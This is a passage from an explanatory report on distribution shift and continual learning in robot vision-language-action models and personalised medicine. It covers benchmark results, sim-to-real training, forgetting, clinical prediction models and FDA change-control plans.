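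Physical Intelligence's models avoid this with a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ω,

mixture = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

where τ is between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. In use, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in five or ten small steps. Different starting noise can lead it left or right of the cup, but rarely through the middle.

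### Unfamiliar homes

Most early tests of VLA models used settings similar to those in the training data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in new homes. The training data included about 400 hours of demonstrations from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other robots and the web. In use, the model first writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it.

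In three real homes that were not in the training data, π0.5 put items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The tasks took about two to five minutes, and Black and colleagues report that the model succeeded consistently over ten trials of each. They gave partial credit, so a robot that put away half the dishes scored about 50%.

They also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This supports the idea that variety between domains matters separately from the number of examples. But variety of homes was not enough, since models without the data from other sources did much worse, even when they had trained in the test homes. Web data made no significant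 difference to whole household tasks, but it helped the robot pick out kinds of object missing from its demonstrations.

By April 2026, π0.7 could also do some tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, a large industrial robot folded shirts although all the folding data came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the robot remotely and had also never folded shirts with it. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators demonstrating on smaller robots had often approached it at an angle.

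Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure which tasks were really new, because the dataset is so large that it may contain related scenes. But they did test the value of variety directly, and found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data harmed performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

In September 2026 the robotics company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on humanoid robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials.

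According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all of 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel and place it in a basket, or make a bed, depending on the task. Partial success earned no credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the model on all three tasks in other places. The result therefore measures generalisation to new homes and provides little evidence about new tasks.

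The human dataset also addresses the shortage of demonstrations. Figure says the dataset grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second. At that rate, it gains 400 hours in under 12 minutes, which is as much as Black and colleagues had from their mobile robots. Human recordings don't contain a robot's joint movements, but the rise from 9% to 56% suggests that much of what a model learns from them transfers to robots.

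### Tests by outside researchers

Physical Intelligence and Figure measured these results themselves. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues, from several universities and companies, tested eight models, including the older π0.5 but neither π0.7 nor Helix 2.5. Operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks using whatever objects were there. They ran two models on each task without knowing which was which. None of the models had been trained for the specific task.

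No model completed more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories, such as stacking objects or using tools. The success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1–4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4% on those rated 9–10.

Three of the eight were general-purpose models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In 901 direct comparisons with VLA models, they got further 394 times, got less far 265 times and tied the rest. Astra and Opus 5.5 had clear leads, while Grok did worse than the VLA models it faced. Specialised robot training therefore gave the VLA models no overall advantage on tasks they had not trained for.

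In a second set of tests, Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, at the test site and with the same robot, and fine-tuned the five VLA models on them. π0.5 then succeeded in 77.6% of trials with a cheap single arm, 84.0% with a research arm and 93.6% with a two-armed robot. On a humanoid, no model completed any task. The improvement over the first set of tests shows that a model can become fairly reliable at a specific task with a modest amount of local data, but it isn't a pure measure of adaptation, because the tasks were different.

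The models' ranking before fine-tuning poorly predicted their ranking afterwards. Results also varied widely between tasks. After fine-tuning, one model opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while another put the marker in its holder in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer.

Success rates in the first set of tests, without task-specific training, are much lower than the 56% and 60–80% that Figure and Physical Intelligence report. These results don't contradict each other, because Helix 2.5 had trained on its three tasks and Physical Intelligence chose its own tasks and robots. Someone who buys a robot for whatever needs doing at home would use it more like the operators who made up their own tasks.

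### Moving the camera or the soup

Tests in simulation can change one thing at a time. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, normally tests models in nearly the same conditions as in training, and many score above 90%. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven conditions separately. The table shows success rates for two of the ten models they tested:

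| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Background textures | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% |

Some of these changes turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, but others moved it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away. A camera on the robot's wrist helped, since it moves with the hand and keeps the same close view. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when the main camera moved.

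Adding distracting objects lowered success only slightly for several models, but moving the target object lowered it much more. This suggests the models had partly learned to reach for a location instead of the object.

Rewording an instruction may have little effect because the model is ignoring the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup. In training, the scene was presumably enough to identify the task, so the model could succeed without using the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested for the same fault by asking robots to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, the reverse of the training data. π0.7 did much better at this than earlier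 models from the same company.

More varied training helps robots handle some changes more than others. After Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied simulated runs, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% from new starting positions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model did better from new starting positions (96.2%) than with a moved camera (60.9%). The model's total success rate was 87.8%, 2.1 points above that of π0.5.

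How developers add the variety matters too. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), simply mixing in images from other viewpoints raised the success rate from 16.8% to 74.7% when the camera was moved, but lowered it from 91.1% to 78.7% when the camera was in its usual place. Training on pairs of images that showed the same moment from two viewpoints, and penalising the model if its movements differed between the two, gave success rates of 87.2% with the camera moved and 94.2% with it in its usual place.

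Once a model has trained with moved cameras, a moved camera is no longer a new domain, so these gains may not extend to changes left out of training. Performance still drops sharply in other simulated tests from 2026. In *X2Real* (2026), one model's score fell from 53.9% to 34.3% under unfamiliar conditions. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which requires common sense about objects, no model exceeded 30% on any task, and success fell to zero when the target was inside a container.

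### Training in simulation

Simulation could also ease the shortage of data, because simulated robots can practise continuously without breaking anything. But a simulator never matches reality exactly. Nguyen and colleagues list differences in sensing, calibration, physical behaviour and visual appearance that can make simulated results differ from real ones. This sim-to-real gap is a distribution shift that developers introduce by training robots in simulation.

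One response is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's settings so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. Suppose a robot has to push a box that weighs 10 newtons. If the simulator's friction coefficient is always 0.5, the box moves when the force exceeds 5 newtons, and the robot can learn to push with a fixed force of 5.5. That push fails on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.7, where the box needs 7 newtons. If the coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.9 in training, no single gentle push works every time. Training then favours a better method, such as pushing harder until the box moves, which also works on the real floor.

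Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controller that the company trained entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive randomisation, and transferred directly to real robots. But randomisation covers only the properties that developers think to vary and can simulate. It would not help the box-pushing robot if the real box had a loose lid and the simulated ones didn't. Folding cloth and tidying cluttered rooms involve many properties that are hard to anticipate or simulate, which may be one reason Physical Intelligence and Figure train for household tasks on recordings of real robots and people.

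### Less forgetting after pre-training

A household robot also has to learn new tasks without losing old ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study from March, trained models on sequences of ten simulated LIBERO tasks. It compared two pre-trained VLA models, π0 and GR00T N1.5, with small models trained from scratch. While learning each new task, the models also replayed a fixed sample of data from every earlier one. With a sample of 20%, the averages over four sequences were:

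| Model | Pre-trained | Success just after learning a task | Later loss on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Yes | 91.9% | 2.7 points |
| π0 | Yes | 76.8% | −1.6 points (a gain) |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | No | 69.6% | 12.7 points |
| BC-Transformer | No | 58.5% | 24.5 points |
| BC-ViT | No | 50.8% | 19.3 points |

The resistance to forgetting depends on replay. With only 2% replay, the pre-trained models lost about 10–20 points and the small ones 40–50. With 0.2%, all the models forgot nearly everything. Without replay, π0 lost an average of 69.6 points on one sequence and GR00T lost 75.2. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, reduced π0's average loss only to 60.8 points and did not help GR00T.

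The VLA models are also much larger than the others, so the researchers trained a copy of π0 from scratch to separate the effect of pre-training from that of size. With 20% replay, this copy forgot no more than the pre-trained versions, but it learned less, with an average success rate of 65.5% compared with 86.3%. A version that started from a vision-language model, without robot pre-training, averaged 89.9%. Pre-training on images and text therefore seems to account for most of the benefit in these tests. The pre-trained models' advantage in retention appeared mainly when the replay sample was small.

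Much of the forgetting was also easy to reverse. After learning another task, π0 regained its best performance on the previous one with 6–11% of the original training steps, while the small BC-Transformer needed 33–187%. Like the language models that recovered old facts after brief retraining, the pre-trained π0 seems to have kept knowledge that it temporarily failed to use.

These are short sequences of similar tasks in one simulator, and the researchers measured only how well the models retained the ability to do those tasks. A robot that learns its owner's ten chores this way might still lose other abilities it gained in pre-training.

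### Robots that learn from practice

A robot trained only on demonstrations has data only on situations that human operators encountered. When it practises by itself, it also gets data on the situations its mistakes lead to. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialised models, called π*0.6, for tasks such as making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

Ai and colleagues then added the data from that practice, including failures, to the training data for π0.7. Copying failures would normally teach a model to fail, so they labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When they run the model, they ask it for high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes. The single general model matched the π*0.6 specialists on their own tasks, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour than they did. It did worse on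 all of these tasks when the researchers removed either the labels or the robots' own attempts from training. In a separate laundry test, adding lower-quality demonstrations improved the model when they were labelled, but could harm it when they were not.

The robots improve through practice, but the company has to train a new model on the data from that practice. Training on the combined data avoids much of the risk of forgetting, though it requires another large training run. This process is more like the periodic retraining of language models than like continual learning by a robot in someone's home.

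Coaching π0.7 with step-by-step instructions is a way to teach it a new task with less effort. For example, a person can guide it through loading an air fryer with written or spoken steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues trained a second model on records of such sessions to give the instructions, and the robot then did about as well as it had with a human coach. This works only if the robot can already carry out each step.

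Customers who need other movements still have to provide data. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets companies upload their own recordings and fine-tune the latest models for their robots.

### A soft arm with fixed and fast-changing connections

Some changes happen too quickly for retraining. A soft robotic arm, made of flexible material such as rubber, bends differently when it picks up a weight or when one of its artificial muscles fails. Tech Briefs describes a controller for such arms, which researchers in Singapore, the United States and China reported in *Science Advances* in January 2026. Its "structural" connections learn basic movements before use and provide a stable foundation, while its "plastic" connections change continually as the arm moves. Some language models similarly divide their weights into slow and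 fast ones.

As a simplified example, suppose the fixed part commands the arm to rise 10 cm, but an added weight makes it stop 2 cm short. If the fast part adds half of the error to the command at each cycle, the error halves each time, from 2 cm to 1 cm to 0.5 cm. But if it adds two and a half times the error, the arm overshoots by 3 cm, then falls 4.5 cm short, and swings further each time. Fast learning can therefore make a robot unstable, and the controller includes a stability measure to keep its movements smooth while it adapts.

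The researchers tested the controller on two arms, one driven by cables and the other by a metal alloy that changes shape. It reduced tracking error by 44–55% under heavy disturbances, and the arms stayed stable when up to half of their artificial muscles failed. The controller could follow paths, place objects and control the shape of the whole arm without retraining. Its task is narrower than a household robot's, because its fast connections adjust movements the arm has already learned and would not teach it a new skill such as folding a shirt.

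## Personalised medicine

Personalised medicine means choosing a treatment to suit the individual patient, for example by predicting who will respond to a drug. A model used for this is often applied to new domains, because hospitals differ in their scanners, record-keeping and treatment protocols, and their patients differ in age, ancestry and severity of illness. Medical practice also changes over time. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* therefore separates tests on other groups of patients, tests on a later period and tests in other places. Each patient is also a new domain, because two people with the same diagnosis and test results can respond differently to the same drug.

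Labelled examples are scarce at all these levels. A robotics company can record more demonstrations when it needs them, but a medical label is often an outcome that takes weeks or years to appear. If a model predicts kidney failure within five years, the patients with complete outcomes in its training data entered the study at least five years ago. Other patients drop out, so their outcomes are never recorded. Each patient's record also shows only the result of the treatment they received, not what another drug would have done. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their data.

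Most researchers test their models on data from the same source as the training data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies that applied AI to kidney disease. Only 21 tested a model at another location or on an independent group of patients, and none tested it on a later period. In psychiatry, *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews in which 20.0% and 29.9% of studies included an external test.

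### Five schizophrenia trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, *Science*, January 2024) measured how much a model's apparent accuracy depends on the choice of test. The study used data from five international trials that had randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic drug or a placebo. All five used the same symptom scale and recorded outcomes at four weeks. Of the 1,962 people enrolled, 1,513 had the necessary data. For each trial, the researchers fitted a model to predict remission from 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment.

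They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients with remission and the share of patients without remission that the model identified correctly. About 34% of patients went into remission, so a model that predicted "no remission" for everyone would be right about 66% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range |
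|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to fit the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Patients from a fifth trial, after fitting on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 |

Only three of the 20 transfers from one trial to another were significantly better than chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right data, or that outcomes depend on context. For example, a detail of the treatment protocol may affect the results, but it cannot serve as a predictor within a trial if it is the same for everyone in that trial.

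However, two thirds of the drop from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the trials, before the models were tested in a new domain. Two of the five models were not significantly better than chance even on held-out patients from their own trial. A model that learned little from its own trial would also perform poorly on others, so the final figure is weaker evidence of distribution shift than it appears.

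### Too many predictors

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that the main fault in Chekroud and colleagues' model was that it had too many predictors. With 217 predictors and at most 1,414 training patients, some useless predictors will match the outcome by chance. To test this, they mixed the patients from 18 trials and drew training and test groups at random, which removed any systematic difference between the groups. A model of the same type with 33 predictors had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, bringing the total to 217, the average fell to 0.54. Useless predictors alone can therefore produce Chekroud and colleagues' result.

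With more data and a combination of five methods, balanced accuracy rose to 0.63, and to 0.68 on three trials the researchers had kept out of training. They also left out each of the 18 trials in turn, and in 16 cases accuracy on the missing trial was within the range expected for a random group of patients. The conditions were favourable because the 33 predictors had shown promise in earlier analyses, and all the trials tested risperidone or the closely related drug paliperidone.

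*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) tested models across a larger change of domain, between two groups of patients. One group had long-standing schizophrenia and an average age of 41, and 30.5% were in remission after three months. The other had a first episode of psychosis and an average age of 26, and 67.8% were in remission. A model fitted to the older group had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in that group and 63.5% in the younger one. A model fitted to the younger group did not lose accuracy when moved, scoring 62.4% in that group and 65.7% in the older one. The models predicted the percentage change in symptoms poorly, and their accuracy varied with sex, ethnicity and medication.

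Models can therefore transfer between groups of patients with psychosis, but they are not yet very informative. Suppose 39% of patients go into remission, as in Hieronymus and colleagues' three unseen trials, and a model correctly identifies 68% of those who will and 68% of those who won't. When the model predicts remission, it will be right about 57% of the time.

Predicting remission is easier than choosing a treatment. Among patients with four-week results in Hieronymus and colleagues' 18 trials, 36.4% of those on a drug and 31.1% of those on a placebo were in remission. Many of the patients a model correctly predicts will reach remission on a drug would probably have done so without it. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without the drug, but can observe only one of them.

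### Models that recognise the hospital

Medical images can reveal where they were taken, which gives a network a shortcut. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others, and a network could identify an image's source almost perfectly. On new images from these sources, the pneumonia detector scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on the source would have scored 0.86. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the detector scored 0.82.

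Developers have since built medical foundation models, pre-trained on large and varied collections of medical data, but the problem remains. In January 2025 Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen tested ten such models for tissue slides and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. Biological features outweighed the medical centre in only one model, and only slightly. A classifier built on these features could still learn to treat the hospital as evidence of cancer if one hospital treats more cancer patients than another.

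*Forging a Dynamic Memory* (2025) tested a model pre-trained on images and text on a sequence of medical image tasks. Before any training on a task, its average score was 57.5. Fine-tuning it on one task after another lowered its score on tasks it had not yet reached to 51.4 in one order and 47.7 in another. Its final average over all the tasks still rose, from 53.0 for the original model to 70.8 and 58.6 in the two orders. The study also found that even specialised medical models did poorly on a set of harder tasks without further training.

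### Genetic risk scores and ancestry

A polygenic risk score estimates a person's risk of a disease, or a trait such as height, from many genetic variants with small effects:

score = sum over variants of (estimated effect × number of copies the person carries)

Researchers have estimated most of these effects of genetic variants from people of European ancestry. In 2022 Florian Privé and colleagues built genetic scores from British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and tested them on participants of other ancestries. On average, the scores explained 64.7% as much of the variation in traits among people of South Asian ancestry as they did in the British group. The figure was 48.6% for East Asian ancestry and 18% for West African ancestry. All the participants came from the same database, so different measurement methods are unlikely to explain the gap.

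One cause is that a variant in the score is often only a marker. It has no effect itself, but people tend to inherit it with a nearby variant that does. The strength of that link varies between populations. If the marker's correlation with the true cause is 0.9 in one population and 0.3 in another, the marker captures 0.9² = 81% of the cause's contribution in the first and 0.3² = 9% in the second. A larger study of the first population would estimate the marker's effect more precisely but would not strengthen the link in the second. Data from several ancestries can help to identify the true cause, just as photographs from several domains can show that an animal's shape is a more reliable way to identify it than the background.

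### From the average patient to one patient

A doctor who sees a new patient has population data but few or no measurements from that person. A standard way to combine the two is shrinkage, which pulls the patient's own average towards the population average:

estimate = w × patient's average + (1 − w) × population average

w = n × between-patient variance / (n × between-patient variance + noise variance)

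Here n is the number of readings from the patient. The between-patient variance measures how much people's true values differ, and the noise variance measures how much one person's readings fluctuate.

Suppose patients at a pain clinic rate their pain from 0 to 10. Their true averages vary around 5 with a variance of 1, and each person's daily ratings have a noise variance of 4. The estimate of a patient's true average combines the mean of their own readings with the clinic mean of 5. The patient's mean gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 after one reading, 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 after four and 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 after sixteen. If that mean is 7, the estimates are 5.4, 6 and 6.6 respectively.

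The table shows the expected squared error of three ways to estimate a patient's true average:

| Readings | Weight on own data | Population average only | Patient's average only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

With one reading, relying only on the patient's own data is four times worse than ignoring it. Shrinkage does best in every row, but it depends on having the right population. Poor transfer between populations harms new patients most. If the clinic borrowed its average from another hospital where patients rate their pain 2 points higher, the estimate would be 1.6 points too high after one reading and 0.4 after sixteen.

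Sixteen daily ratings take about two weeks to collect, but sixteen four-week treatment outcomes would take more than a year, and the patient might change in the meantime. The formula gives old and new readings equal weight because it treats the true value as constant. If the value drifts, recent readings should count for more.

### A brain implant that recalibrates itself

Brain-computer interfaces have to keep adapting to one person, because that person's signals drift. Electrodes in the brain record the activity of nearby neurons, and a decoder, usually a neural network, turns that activity into letters or movements. Over days and weeks the electrodes shift slightly and pick up different neurons, so the same intention produces different signals. Users normally have to stop and copy known sentences to give the decoder new labelled examples.

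In 2023 Chaofei Fan, Nick Hahn and colleagues demonstrated a way to avoid these interruptions with a paralysed man who wrote by imagining handwriting:

1. The decoder turns his brain activity into text, with some errors.
2. A language model corrects the text, for example from "tne door" to "the door".
3. The program treats the corrected text as the right answer and trains the decoder on it.

Over 403 days, the system kept its accuracy at about 94%. Because English stays stable while the signals drift, the language model can supply labels within seconds that would otherwise require a calibration session. If the signals change so much that the text becomes unreadable, the corrections will be wrong and the decoder will learn from false labels. The study had only one participant. Few medical predictions can be checked against anything comparable to spelling, and a prediction of remission can't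 be checked until it is clear whether the patient has recovered.

### Updating a model from one hospital to the next

If hospitals cannot share patient data, they can pass a model from one to the next and let each train it further, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse on data it learned from earlier. Gupta, Singh and colleagues studied this problem in *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021), using a network that rates breast density in mammograms. They trained it on about 104,000 images from 33 institutions and then fine-tuned it on 8,603 images from Massachusetts General Hospital. The original network did poorly on the new hospital's images, and after ordinary fine-tuning it did poorly on images from the original institutions.

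Part of the problem was batch normalisation, which subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. The network stores both numbers during training, and ordinary fine-tuning replaces them with the new hospital's. Suppose a feature averages 100 at the old institutions and 140 at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 20 at both. An image from an old institution with a value of 120 should give (120 − 100)/20 = 1, but with the new numbers it gives −1. Later layers then receive a low value where they were trained on a high one.

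Gupta and colleagues kept the old averages and standard deviations and added elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights. They measured agreement with radiologists by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a very strong penalty, the network scored 0.67 on the old institutions but only 0.23 at the new hospital. With a moderate penalty, it scored 0.66 on the old institutions and 0.62 at the new hospital. Training on all the data together gave 0.67 on both. The penalty was ineffective when the network used the new hospital's averages.

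The best penalty was 200 times stronger for the change of hospital than for a change of scanner in a separate experiment, so developers can't choose one value and reuse it. To find the right value, they have to test each candidate on images from both the old and new institutions. The study also covered only one update.

*MedCL-Bench* tests longer sequences. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, trained a model with 222 million weights on ten sets of biomedical text in turn, with tasks such as answering questions about research and identifying drug interactions. They repeated this for eight task orders. The table shows average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end for eight of the eleven methods:

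| Method | Average over eight orders | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.5% | 19.4–36.2% |
| O-LoRA | 42.1% | 35.1–47.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 48.1% | 41.3–56.2% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 59.1% | 51.9–69.9% |
| Replay | 60.3% | 58.1–63.6% |
| GEM | 70.9% | 66.8–73.7% |
| Adapters | 72.5% | 72.0–73.3% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 76.1% | 75.2–77.0% |

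GEM uses stored examples to block updates that would increase the loss on old tasks. Both GEM and replay kept only five examples per task, which may explain why replay did worse here than in other studies. The penalty that treats all weights equally beat elastic weight consolidation in all eight orders, although measuring each weight's importance is supposed to be an improvement. The strength of the two penalties may explain this result.

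Keeping one adapter per task is easier in hospitals than in a public chatbot, because the software can usually identify which hospital it is running in and load the right adapter. A hospital that joins later still has no adapter until it has collected labelled data.

Joint training, which retrains the model on all the data, took about twice as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning on the main model and about six times as much on a larger one. Replay took roughly four to nine times as much across the models tested. Where hospitals can pool their data, joint training may therefore take less computing time than replay and be more accurate. Restricted access to data is a stronger reason to use continual learning in medicine than saving computing time.

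The ranking of methods also depends on the model. In one task order with shorter training, GEM scored 68.8% with the main model, but 38.2% with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion weights and 55.6% with one of 4 billion. Zeng and colleagues used public research datasets, not patient records, and each new stage was a different task instead of the same task at another hospital. Their results show which methods limit forgetting on medical language, but a hospital would have to test those methods on its own patient records.

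### Changes approved in advance

Forgetting is also a regulatory problem, because a device that passed its tests may no longer meet the same standard after an update. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change. Since 2022 the law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for an AI device should contain:

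- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives examples of suitable changes. A manufacturer could retrain a model on new data of the same kind to improve its accuracy, adapt it to accept images from another source, or add support for a group of patients within the approved population once the manufacturer has enough data on them. Each change must be specific and testable, and keep the device within its intended use.

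One example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as the rates of correctly identified cancers and correctly cleared tissue stay above set levels. The manufacturer can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new application. It must apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not cover dose changes.

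FDA officials said in the webinar that devices that learn automatically can have a plan, and advised manufacturers to limit the range of automatic updates. Healthcare Dive reports that a plan should state whether changes depend on the clinical site or the individual patient. A shrinkage formula with fixed variances would be fairly easy to describe in such a plan, since anyone can calculate in advance how far a given set of readings could move the estimate.

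A model that changes all its weights in response to whatever it encounters doesn't fit this system. Its manufacturer cannot list the changes beforehand, and so cannot specify a test for each one or assess their combined effect. Testing each patient's version afterwards is also impractical, because one patient provides few outcomes. With 16 outcomes, the standard deviation of the measured error rate can be as high as 12.5 percentage points, compared with one point for 2,500 outcomes. A manufacturer could instead test the updating procedure on many patients and limit each update to the range those tests covered.
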